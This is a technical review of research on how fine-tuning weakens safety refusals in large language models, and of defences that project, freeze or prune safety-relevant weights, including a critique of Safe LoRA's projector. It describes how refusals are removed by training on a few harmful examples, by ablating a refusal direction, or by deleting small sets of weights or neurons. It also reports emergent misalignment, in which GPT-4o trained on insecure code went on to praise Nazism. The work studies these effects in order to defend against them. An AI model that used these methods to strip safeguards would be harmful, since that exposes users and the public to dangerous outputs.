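# Projecting fine-tuning weight updates onto safety-relevant parameter subspaces

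## Fine-tuning updates, projections and safety directions

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, which yields a base model. They then train it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, which yields an aligned model. Companies and researchers often train the aligned model further on their own data, such as mathematics problems or medical questions. This last step, fine-tuning, changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. It also tends to weaken the refusals that safety training produced, sometimes even when the new data is unrelated to safety.

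Some remedies modify the fine-tuning weight update directly. They are based on the premise that safety depends on a limited set of directions in weight space, so a researcher can measure how much of the update lies along those directions and then remove, keep or add to that part. Other researchers look for safety directions in activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a particular input. Both approaches use the same linear algebra, but it is an open question whether weight directions predict and prevent safety loss as reliably as activation directions do.

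### What fine-tuning does to safety

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two aligned models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, and tested each on 330 harmful instructions before and after. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with compliant answers for five epochs (full passes through the data) cost less than $0.20 and raised its share of fully harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%. Llama-2's share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with fifty.

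Fine-tuning on benign data can also weaken safety. One epoch on Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2. Dolly, a similar dataset, had a somewhat smaller effect. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made this effect worse.

Newer models have the same problem. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only 100 Alpaca examples for five epochs, and its rate of unsafe answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. These rates are far higher than those from 2023, but Guo, Chen and colleagues also used a higher learning rate and much smaller batches than Qi and colleagues used for Llama-2 on Alpaca, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether newer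 models are more fragile.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether a few unusual examples caused the problem. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely the weight change each would produce resembles the change harmful data would produce, then trained on the 100 least similar. The unsafe rate still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples, so avoiding suspicious examples helped but fell far short of solving the problem. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise found in their own tests that purely benign samples can compromise instruction-tuned models. They call this safety alignment drift, a term that also covers the opposite fault, when a model starts to refuse harmless requests. Repairs need to be checked for this fault too, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test made up only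 of harmful requests.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws but did not mention them. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazi ideology and gave violent or illegal advice in reply to innocent questions unrelated to code. The researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the later GPT-4.1.

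Emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusals. Models trained on insecure code typically still refused explicit harmful requests, whereas models trained to comply with such requests did not show the same broad misbehaviour. A direction that tracks refusal may therefore be of little use for emergent misalignment, and a method that protects against one may not protect against the other.

### How studies measure the loss

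The measure of refusal that takes the fewest resources is a keyword search, which counts any answer containing a listed phrase, such as "I'm sorry", as a refusal. This produces both false positives and false negatives. Qi and colleagues describe an answer that explained how to smuggle drugs onto a flight but was counted as a refusal because it contained the word "illegal". Another answer declined to link vaccines to autism and argued the opposite, but the search counted it as harmful because it used none of the listed phrases.

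Many studies use a second language model as a judge instead. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the usage policy, the request and the answer, and had it score harmfulness from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (the model fulfils the request completely). They report the average score and the harmfulness rate, which is the share of answers that score 5. The two can give quite different impressions of the same change. Alpaca training raised Llama-2's harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 16.1%, but its average score only from 1.05 to 1.79.

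Other studies have the judge make a yes-or-no decision and report the percentage of unsafe answers, often called the attack success rate. Guo and colleagues did this with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Results can depend more on the scoring method than on the model. For the same GPT-3.5 Turbo after one epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca, the keyword search flagged 44.6% of answers, the GPT-4 judge gave 31.8% the top score, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 1.8%. The moderation tool looks mainly for toxic or explicit language, which calmly worded instructions for writing malware do not contain.

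The requests used to test for emergent misalignment are harmless, so refusal is not a useful measure of it. Betley and colleagues instead sampled answers to eight open questions (one asks what the model would do as ruler of the world) and had GPT-4o rate the harm in each from 0 to 100. After a similar judge filtered out incoherent answers, they measured the share of the remaining answers that were misaligned. This share was higher when the required answer format resembled the models' training data.

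### Layers, weight updates and LoRA

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices. A layer takes in an activation x, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and multiplies it by its weight matrix W to produce an output y = Wx. Full fine-tuning may alter every entry of every such matrix. Subtracting the old matrix from the new one gives the weight update, ΔW, and the layer now computes

y = Wx + ΔWx.

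The second term contains every change that fine-tuning made to this layer. For the earlier training stages, subtracting the base model's weights from the aligned model's gives the alignment difference, V. Many methods use V as a proxy for the changes made by safety training, but it is imperfect because the same stage of training usually taught the model to follow instructions too.

Full updates take a lot of computation and storage. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed freezing W and training only a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. If W is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r caps how many independent directions the update can have. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a full update has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. After training, the user can add BA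 to W and run the model at its original speed. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3, where the full rank was 12,288.

A low-rank update can still be unsafe, because rank limits how many directions an update has but doesn't determine which ones. Betley and colleagues review later work that produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-one adapter. Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1's unsafe rate was 2.4% with LoRA, compared with 75.4% with full fine-tuning. After 5,000 examples, the LoRA rate was 44.8%.

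### Subspaces and projectors

The standard tool for finding an update's directions is the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has an input direction v (the right singular vector), an output direction u (the left singular vector) and a strength σ (the singular value). "Left" and "right" refer to the vectors' positions in the formula. A piece multiplies the component of an activation x along v by σ and outputs the result along u. By convention, the strongest piece comes first. An adapter of rank r has at most r pieces.

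A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of some chosen directions. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular directions of length one, the matrix P = UUᵀ is the projector onto the subspace they span. Multiplying a vector by P keeps the part inside the subspace and deletes the rest. The complement, I − P, where I is the identity matrix, does the reverse.

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and suppose that its first output coordinate carries safety:

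ΔW = [[3, 1], [0, 4]], U = (1, 0)ᵀ, PΔW = [[3, 1], [0, 0]].

The squared size of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries, which is 9 + 1 + 16 = 26 for the whole update and 9 + 1 = 10 for the projected part. The energy ratio is the share of the update's squared size that lies inside the subspace, here 10/26, or about 0.38. The other 16/26 lies in the complement.

The ratio of 0.38 is below chance. A random update spreads its energy evenly on average, so a subspace with one of two output dimensions should contain half of it. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, a subspace of 16 directions should contain about 0.4%, so a ratio of 5% would be about thirteen times chance. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) reject the comforting inference people draw from this arithmetic, that if safety occupies a few directions among billions, an update for an unrelated task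 should almost entirely miss them. They derive their own sensitive subspace from Fisher information, a matrix that records how strongly the model's output probabilities change as the weights move in each direction.

The energy ratio also depends on how the researcher built the subspace U, and cannot be interpreted without that information. The strongest output direction of the example update is (1, 2)/√5, with a squared singular value of 18. If that were the safety direction, the ratio for the same update would be 18/26, or 0.69.

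The projector's effect depends on which side of the update it is applied to. Projecting on the left, as in PΔWx, restricts what the update can add to the layer's output, whatever the input. With a projector Q on the right, as in ΔWQx, the update's contribution depends only on the part of the input that lies in Q's subspace, so an activation perpendicular to that subspace produces the same layer output as before fine-tuning. Null-space projection uses this to make an update vanish on chosen inputs, as *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does with harmful prompts.

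Published methods differ on both choices. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) builds its subspace from the top right singular vectors of the alignment difference, and tests updates with their component in that subspace kept and with it removed. *CSULoRA* (2026) takes directions from both sides of the alignment difference, which splits an update into four blocks, and penalises every block except the one in the alignment subspace on both sides. *OPLoRA* (2025), which aims to prevent forgetting in general, also projects on both sides but keeps only what falls outside the dominant directions of the original weights.

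There are two opposite intuitions about which part of an update is safe. One is that the part along the alignment difference is consistent with safety training and the rest is suspect. Safe LoRA, an early method for projecting finished adapters, is based on this view. The other is that a new task should leave the important directions unchanged. The algebra does not favor either view, so only experiments can settle which is right for a given subspace.

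### Directions in activation space

The usual way to find an activation direction is to take a difference of means. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded activations in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. At a given layer and token position, let μ be the average activation over the harmful instructions and ν the average over the harmless ones. The candidate refusal direction is

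r = μ − ν.

They computed one candidate for r at each layer and each position after the instruction, and chose the one that best controlled refusal on separate validation prompts without otherwise changing behaviour much. To test r, they scaled it to unit length, giving r̂, and removed that direction from every activation x by replacing x with x − r̂r̂ᵀx. This is the complement projector again, with r̂ in place of U. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests across 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Adding r instead made the models refuse harmless requests, including a question about the benefits of yoga.

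The same deletion can be made exactly in the weights. Replacing every matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − r̂r̂ᵀW, a projection on the left, prevents the model from producing the direction. An activation direction can thus supply the U for a weight projection. *Spectral Surgery* (2026) explains that this works cleanly only for certain matrices. The attention output and the second stage of each feed-forward block write directly into the residual stream, so their output directions are comparable across layers. Matrices such as those that compute attention queries write into spaces of their own.

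Refusal may not correspond to a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of several sets of prompts that call for non-compliance, and treats its interventions as tests of relevance, not as proof of causal mediation. The choice of contrast also matters, because harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in topic as well as in whether the model refuses. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) instead contrasts refused cases with non-refused ones.

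A weight update is fixed once training ends, but the shift it causes in the activations depends on the input. In the two-by-two example, the input (1, 0) produces the shift (3, 0), which lies wholly along the safety coordinate. The input (1, −3) produces (0, −12), a much larger shift with no safety component. The energy ratio is 0.38 in both cases. It describes the average effect only if inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong in all directions, which is not true of the activations of a real model.

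In a deep network, a layer's output also shifts because earlier layers have changed. If a layer used to receive x and now receives x′, its output changes by ΔWx′ + W(x′ − x), and the second term can be large even when the layer's own update is small. The size of a weight update is therefore a poor guide to the size of the activation shift, and vice versa. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), for example, reports that safety training with LoRA produced larger weight updates but smaller activation shifts on benign inputs.

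### Forecasting and preventing

Two kinds of claims about safety directions need different evidence. The first is that a measurement predicts the loss of safety. Testing this requires many fine-tuned models and a score for each, computed without looking at its answers to harmful requests. The score should rank the models by safety loss more accurately than a simple baseline, such as the size of the update or the number of training steps. The second claim is that acting on the measured direction prevents the loss. Testing this requires an intervention that preserves the new skill and a comparison with an equally large change in an arbitrary direction, because undoing any large part of an update moves the model back towards its safe starting point.

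An update's safety component could predict damage even if deleting it would do little to prevent that damage. For example, a high learning rate could enlarge the component and break refusals by another route. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that activations recorded before narrow fine-tuning could predict alignment scores on individual questions afterwards. This result does not show whether changing those activations would have kept the model aligned.

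Remedies can also work without a forecast. Guo and colleagues studied a Llama model with extra safety training whose unsafe rate was 59.6% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. They made each answer begin with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", which lowered the rate to 2.1% without changing or measuring the weights. In a variant with less safety training, the same method lowered the rate only from 85.7% to 34.9%.

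## Removing and freezing weights to find what safety depends on

The most direct way to find which weights safety depends on is to delete some and check whether the model still refuses harmful requests. If it stops refusing but still answers ordinary questions well, the deleted weights mattered for safety in particular. Researchers can then freeze those weights during fine-tuning to try to preserve safety. They have tried both steps on single weights, neurons and whole layers. Deleting the chosen parts usually breaks refusals, but freezing them often fails to preserve refusals.

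### Separating safety from general ability

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, studied the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. They built a safety set, which paired harmful instructions with refusals, and a utility set of ordinary Alpaca instructions and answers. They then scored every weight on each set. Their main score, SNIP, estimates how much the loss L (the model's error in predicting the given answer) would change if a weight became zero:

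score = |W_ij × ∂L/∂W_ij|, averaged over the examples.

A weight scores high if it is large and the loss is sensitive to it. A second score, Wanda, doesn't use the loss. It is the weight's absolute value multiplied by the overall size of the activations that reach it.

A weight can also score high on the safety set because the model needs it for everything. When Wei and colleagues deleted the top safety weights in the 7B model, refusals stopped, but average accuracy on six standard tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. They therefore selected the top few percent of weights by safety score and left out any that also ranked near the top for utility.

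They applied the same idea to directions. For each weight matrix W, they collected the inputs X that reach it during the safe answers, computed the outputs WX, and took the leading left singular vectors as the main output directions for safety. The utility set gave a second group of directions. With Π_s and Π_u as the projectors onto the two groups, they subtracted

(I − Π_u)Π_sW

from W. This deletes what the matrix writes along the safety directions, except for whatever lies along the utility directions.

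Deleting less than 3% of the weights in this selective way raised the attack success rate to nearly 100%, both for plain harmful requests and for two kinds of jailbreak, while accuracy stayed above 0.5. Deleting directions instead of weights had a similar effect. In one case, the researchers deleted the top six safety directions and spared the top 96 utility directions, out of 4,096. The model then complied with 71% of plain harmful requests, and its accuracy was still 0.58.

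These rates come from a keyword search, which can count incoherent answers as successful attacks. The accuracy tests only partly rule this out, because they are multiple-choice and don't require the model to write its own answers.

Wei and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each attention head's activations to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones, and more than half of the classifiers reached over 95% accuracy. But deleting the heads with the most accurate classifiers damaged safety less than deleting the selected weights did, for the same loss of general ability. So a part of the model can carry information about harm without being what refusals mainly depend on.

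### Freezing the same weights

Wei and colleagues next froze the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on a few Alpaca examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the fine-tuned model failed to refuse.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
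| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing almost 10% of the weights, over three times the share whose deletion broke the model, made practically no difference. Freezing more helped after fine-tuning on ten examples, but after 50, even freezing two-thirds of the weights did little. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism, though this experiment did not trace any.

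A weight can be necessary for refusals even if freezing it doesn't protect them. Suppose that in a toy model, one weight turns a harmful request into a signal of 2 and a harmless request into 0, and a later layer refuses whenever the signal exceeds 1. Deleting the weight makes the signal 0 for both requests, which ends all refusals. But freezing the weight doesn't preserve refusals if fine-tuning can raise the later layer's threshold to 3. Deleting a weight tests only the current model, so it can't show whether freezing that weight would preserve refusals in the other models that training could reach.

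More recent results for freezing are better, but still partial. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, fine-tuned a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B on a downstream task and averaged its harmfulness over plain requests and three jailbreak methods. The score was 53.8 with nothing frozen, 34.0 with 10% of the weights frozen and 18.4 with 50% frozen (lower is safer). Freezing half the weights also limits how much the model can change in general, and the comparison has no random freeze of the same size to separate this effect from that of protecting safety-relevant weights. Kim and colleagues attribute the incomplete protection to the coordinates in which the weights are written, and their method changes these coordinates before freezing.

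### Safety layers

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) looks for a block of neighbouring layers instead of scattered weights. It first compares activations at the last token of different questions, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. In the early layers, a harmless and a harmful question look as similar as two harmless ones. In the middle layers, a gap opens between the two kinds of pair and later levels off. According to *Panacea* (2025), which reviews this work, base models show no noticeable gap, which suggests that safety training produced it.

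The second step is to find the edges of the block. The researchers multiply all the weights in a candidate block by a constant and ask the model 731 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Strengthening a safety layer should make the model refuse more of them, so they extend the block layer by layer until the number of refusals peaks. For some models, they instead shrink the weights and look for the fewest refusals. This gave layers 6–12 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6–14 for Llama-2-7b-chat, 6–11 for gemma-2b-it and 11–15 for Phi-3-mini.

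The resulting defence, safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT), sets the gradients of these layers to zero so that training changes only the other layers. SPPFT largely preserved refusals where full fine-tuning destroyed them, in tests on both ordinary instruction data and backdoor data, which trains a model to misbehave when a trigger appears.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tried to reproduce the search. The first step reproduced well, with much the same pattern in all four models for each of ten sets of harmful questions, but the second step did not. The original code for counting refusals was unavailable, so they used keyword lists and a GPT-4 judge, which agreed closely with a human rater. Across three sets of dangerous-sounding questions, the number of refusals peaked at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 for Llama 2, and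 at 13, 16 and 28 for Llama 3. The widening gap in the middle layers is therefore repeatable, but the exact edges of the block depend on the questions.

Which layers are chosen also depends on how importance is defined. *SLDR* (2026) separates layers that increase refusals when strengthened from layers that decrease them when strengthened, which earlier searches did not do explicitly.

### How fine-tuning gets round frozen layers

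Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested layer freezing under harder conditions, using harmful training data and six aligned models from four families. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples removed almost all refusals. To locate the damage, they ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the original's. Doing this in the early layers had little effect, but from a certain depth onwards it restored refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, that depth was around layer 15 to 17 of 32.

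They then froze every layer up to this depth and repeated the training. Llama's refusal rate fell from 92–96% before fine-tuning to 0–1%, and the other five models also refused almost nothing. Freezing the published safety layers worked little better. The four models with published blocks refused 0–19% of harmful requests, and freezing the same number of layers elsewhere gave similar results. These results show that the protection fails against someone who trains on enough harmful examples, but they do not refute the original SPPFT result, which used different training data.

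Lee and colleagues also located the damage by restoring the original model's activations at different layers of Llama. After unrestricted fine-tuning, refusals came back when the activations were restored at layer 15, even though the layers above it had also changed. When layers 0–17 were frozen during training, refusals came back at layer 27 or 28 instead. Training that could reach only the upper layers changed each of them more and broke refusals there. This is much more direct evidence than Wei and colleagues had that fine-tuning can break refusals by an alternative route.

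The fine-tuned models' activations often still differed between harmful and harmless requests. Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the original models' activations and applied it unchanged after fine-tuning. It still ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 75% to 99.5% of the time. But its fixed decision threshold no longer worked, and accuracy was 60% or less in 49 of 72 tests. This resembles the toy model, where the signal survives but no longer crosses the threshold.

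Three base models separated the same prompts almost as well as their aligned versions, so most of this ability seems to come from pre-training. This seems to conflict with the idea that safety training creates the distinction in the middle layers. But both findings can be true, because a trained classifier can detect a weak direction that barely affects the average similarity between prompts.

On all six models, freezing the layers did reduce the share of answers that a separate safety classifier rated unsafe. For OLMo-2-13B, the share was 23–63% with freezing and 89–95% without it. Many of these answers contained a legal or ethical warning but did not count as explicit refusals.

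Freezing also worked better against small amounts of harmful data. Llama kept refusing after ten harmful examples, but not after 25. With a mixed dataset that was 5% harmful, it refused 74–92% of harmful requests and still learned the new task, but at 15% harmful it refused only 8–14%. In tests of four models with little harmful data, freezing the identified layers preserved more refusals on average than freezing the same number of other layers. A company could therefore freeze these layers to guard against a few harmful examples that enter its data by accident.

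### Safety neurons

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, studied neurons, which are larger than single weights but smaller than layers. They define a neuron as one row or column of a weight matrix, and measure its importance by how much the layer's output changes when it is removed. A safety neuron is one whose importance exceeds a threshold for every harmful query in a test set.

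Deactivating about 0.5% of neurons raised the average attack success rate from 4.2% to 87.2% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 19.0% to 82.8% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 36.7% to 86.5% in Mistral-7B-Instruct. Average scores for knowledge and mathematics fell by no more than three points. Deactivating the same number of random neurons changed little, but this is a weak control because most neurons matter little for anything. A stricter control would deactivate neurons that are equally important for harmless queries.

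Zhao and colleagues also studied fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They suspected that this training damages safety through neurons that serve both safety and general language. So before fine-tuning, they gave each model extra safety training that changed only the safety neurons that don't also serve general language. After fine-tuning, Llama 2's attack success rate was 26%, compared with 41% without the extra training. Mistral's was 41% instead of 79%, close to its original 36%. Llama 2's rate was originally 0%, and Zhao and colleagues say the model had too few non-overlapping neurons to return to that level.

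Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, effectively ran the reverse experiment by switching off a model's safety neurons step by step, most important first, while training it to prefer safe answers. By the end they had switched off all the neurons they first identified, so any remaining refusals had to come from other parts of the model. Retrained versions of four models from Google, Meta and Alibaba resisted attacks that delete safety neurons, even when the attacker deleted three times as many as before. Attacks that remove a single refusal direction from the activations also became much less effective.

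So even a finding that certain neurons are necessary for refusal applies only to the weights tested, because the model can learn to refuse without them. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko left fine-tuning attacks out of their threat model, so it is still unknown whether safety spread out in this way also survives further training.

### Where the methods agree

The methods agree most on which layers safety depends on, at least for the most studied models. Deactivating the safety neurons in the first 10 layers was enough to break Llama 2 and Mistral, and the first 16 were enough for Llama 3. *Panacea* and *Surgery* (2026) each compare several ways of ranking layers and conclude that early and middle layers matter most. But much of this evidence comes from Llama models. In tests by Lee and colleagues, refusals came back at around layer 31 of 48 in Qwen2.5-14B and layer 39 of 48 in Yi-1.5-9B.

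Studies agree less on which type of matrix safety depends on. Zhao and colleagues found 77% of Llama 2's safety neurons in attention. *NeST* (2026) tunes safety neurons in the feed-forward blocks, and Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also place them there. But their detection method compares activations in only two feed-forward matrices, so it could not have found any in attention. Wei and colleagues found less overlap between safety and utility in the feed-forward blocks, so methods that filter out generally useful weights may also favour those blocks.

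Which individual weights and neurons are identified as important for safety depends heavily on the data. Li and colleagues ran several methods on ten safety datasets each. One method, NLSR, selects the largest entries of a LoRA adapter trained for extra safety. For each method, they divided the number of components found with all ten datasets by the number found with at least one, so a value of 1 would mean that the method found the same components with every dataset. They then repeated the calculation without the components that also ranked high for utility.

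| Method | Unit | Overlap | Overlap without utility components |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Safety neurons | Rows and columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | LoRA weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Most of these values indicate more agreement than they seem to, because ten random selections of 1% of the weights would share almost no weights. An overlap of 0.29 for the top 1% by SNIP therefore means that the sets share a substantial core. Much of that core also serves general ability, which is why the overlap drops in the last column. For SNIP and Wanda, datasets on similar topics also tended to give more similar sets, so freezing the weights found with one dataset may miss weights that matter for other kinds of harm. Li and colleagues measured only the overlap and did not test whether deleting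 the shared core alone would stop a model from refusing.

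## Projecting an adapter after training: Safe LoRA and its successors

Freezing weights restricts fine-tuning before it starts, and training can often get round the restriction. Another option is to fine-tune as usual and then edit the finished weight update. This requires no control over the training, and the edit can depend on what the training changed. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early method of this kind, which later studies often use as a baseline. The method needs only the weights of the aligned model and its base model, with no safety data or further training.

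### How Safe LoRA edits an adapter

Safe LoRA treats each weight matrix separately and assumes that the output directions of the alignment difference V (aligned weights minus base weights) carry safety. The exact version of the method projects onto the space spanned by V's columns, using the standard formula

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The simpler projector UUᵀ is the special case in which the columns are perpendicular and have length one. Computing the inverse is slow, at about 2.2 seconds per matrix on a modern GPU, so Hsu and colleagues also propose a substitute that takes less than a hundredth of a second:

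C = VVᵀ/‖V‖_F.

Here ‖V‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of V's squared size.

Safe LoRA then multiplies each adapter's update ΔW by C and computes the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers. It replaces ΔW with CΔW only if the cosine is below a threshold τ. A user can instead choose a number of layers and project those with the lowest cosines. Because ΔW = BA, the edited update is (CB)A, which still fits in an adapter of the same rank.

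Hsu and colleagues hypothesise that the updates with low cosines cause the safety loss, and they leave the other layers unprojected to preserve as much of the new skill as possible. In their experiments, a "layer" means one adapted matrix. They put adapters on the attention query and value matrices, so a model with 32 transformer blocks has 64 adapters.

### Reported results

The most realistic test used 1,000 dialogue-summary examples mixed with 100 harmful examples. With a threshold of 0.35, Safe LoRA projected 7 of the 64 adapters (11%) in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed about 35% of its adapters projected for a good balance between safety and skill. The table gives average harmfulness, scored by GPT-4 from 1 (safest) to 5, and summary quality, measured by ROUGE-1 (word overlap with a reference summary).

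| Model | Harmfulness before fine-tuning | With LoRA | With Safe LoRA | Summary quality with LoRA | With Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.06 | 2.63 | 1.30 | 50.7% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.10 | 1.65 | 1.27 | 49.4% | 49.0% |
| Gemma | 1.03 | 3.80 | 2.21 | 50.0% | 46.5% |

Before fine-tuning, the models' summary scores were between 29% and 34%, so Safe LoRA kept most of the new skill in all three cases. Llama 2 trained on the summaries alone had a harmfulness score of 1.27, so projecting seven adapters removed nearly all the extra damage from the harmful data. The removal was much less complete for Gemma, whose score without harmful examples was 1.04.

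Hsu and colleagues compared Safe LoRA with SafeInstr, a simpler defence that adds examples of safe answers to the training data. Ten such examples worked about as well as Safe LoRA on the mixed data, with harmfulness scores of 1.32 for Llama 2 and 1.24 for Llama 3. But they did little for Llama 2 when the training data was Alpaca, which has about 50,000 harmless examples. Ordinary LoRA training on Alpaca raised the score to 2.25, which SafeInstr lowered to 2.04 and Safe LoRA to 1.09.

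The researchers also trained both Llama models on PureBad, a set of 100 examples, all harmful. When they projected every adapter, both models' scores returned almost exactly to their original values. Llama 2's harmfulness score, which had risen to 4.66, fell to 1.055, compared with 1.058 originally. Its score on MT-Bench, which rates general answers from 1 to 10, was 6.34, compared with 6.31 originally. Llama 2's scores also returned almost exactly to their original values when the researchers applied the method to full fine-tuning instead of LoRA.

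### The exact projector should do nothing

Some of these results are hard to reconcile with the formulas. In Llama-2-7B, the query and value matrices are square, with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. If V is square and has full rank, its columns span the entire output space. The formula then reduces to

Ĉ = V V⁻¹ (Vᵀ)⁻¹ Vᵀ = I,

so the exact projector returns every update unchanged. If V doesn't have full rank, VᵀV has no inverse and the formula is undefined. For a square matrix, the formula therefore never gives a projector that removes part of an update.

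Hsu and colleagues nevertheless report different results for the exact projector and for ordinary LoRA. Their comparison of the two projectors used Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Training data | Measure | Substitute C | Exact projector Ĉ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PureBad | Harmfulness (1–5) | 1.055 | 1.18 |
| PureBad | MT-Bench (1–10) | 6.34 | 5.96 |
| Alpaca | Harmfulness (1–5) | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| Alpaca | MT-Bench (1–10) | 6.35 | 6.30 |

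If Ĉ had been the identity matrix, the harmfulness score on PureBad would have stayed at 4.66. It fell to 1.18, and the paper doesn't explain why. The cause may be numerical error, because inverting VᵀV is unreliable when some of V's directions are much weaker than others, or the code may have computed something other than the printed formula. In either case, the low score is not evidence that the exact projection works as described.

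The paper's rationale is also confusing because it describes V as a single safety-related vector in the space of all possible weight matrices. Projecting onto that vector would turn every update into a multiple of V, which neither Ĉ nor C does.

### The substitute can shrink an update almost to nothing

The substitute C does change updates, but it isn't a projector. A projector multiplies each part of an update by either 1 or 0. If V has singular values s₁, s₂ and so on, C multiplies the part of the update along V's i-th output direction by

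cᵢ = sᵢ²/‖V‖_F.

These factors can be any size from zero upwards, and they scale with V, so making V a hundred times smaller makes every factor a hundred times smaller. The cosine test can't detect this, because shrinking CΔW doesn't change its direction.

An example derived here from the formulas shows the effect. In the first case, V = diag(2, 1), a matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the update has a single column, (1, 1). The second case multiplies this V by 0.01.

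| | V = diag(2, 1) | V = diag(0.02, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| C | diag(1.79, 0.45) | diag(0.0179, 0.0045) |
| Update after multiplying by C | (1.79, 0.45) | (0.0179, 0.0045) |
| Cosine with the original update | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Size relative to the original update | 130% | 1.3% |

With a threshold of 0.9, both updates fail the test and Safe LoRA replaces them. One grows by 30% and the other shrinks to almost nothing, although the two alignment differences point in the same directions. The exact formula gives the identity matrix in both cases.

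Real alignment differences probably resemble the smaller V. If V is square, the average of the factors cᵢ equals the root mean square of V's entries. Those entries are differences between two versions of a large language model's weights, and the weights themselves are usually well below 0.1. If the root mean square of the differences were 0.001, the average factor would also be 0.001. An update concentrated in V's strongest directions would keep more of its magnitude, but no factor can exceed V's largest singular value.

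The cosine is also a poor measure of how closely an update follows the alignment difference. With a true projector, it would equal the square root of the energy ratio, so a threshold of 0.35 would select updates with less than about 12% of their energy in the safety subspace. With C, it is instead

cosine = Σeᵢcᵢ / √(Σeᵢcᵢ²),

where eᵢ is the share of the update's energy along V's i-th direction. This is high whenever C multiplies all parts of the update by similar factors, even if those factors are tiny. In the example, an update of (0, 1) lies entirely along V's weaker direction and still gets a perfect cosine of 1.

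### Projection or deletion

If C nearly deletes the updates it is applied to, Safe LoRA works mostly by switching off selected adapters. That could still be useful, since the cosine test might pick out the right adapters to switch off. But the safety improvement would then come from undoing part of the fine-tuning, and would not show that the directions of V are relevant to safety.

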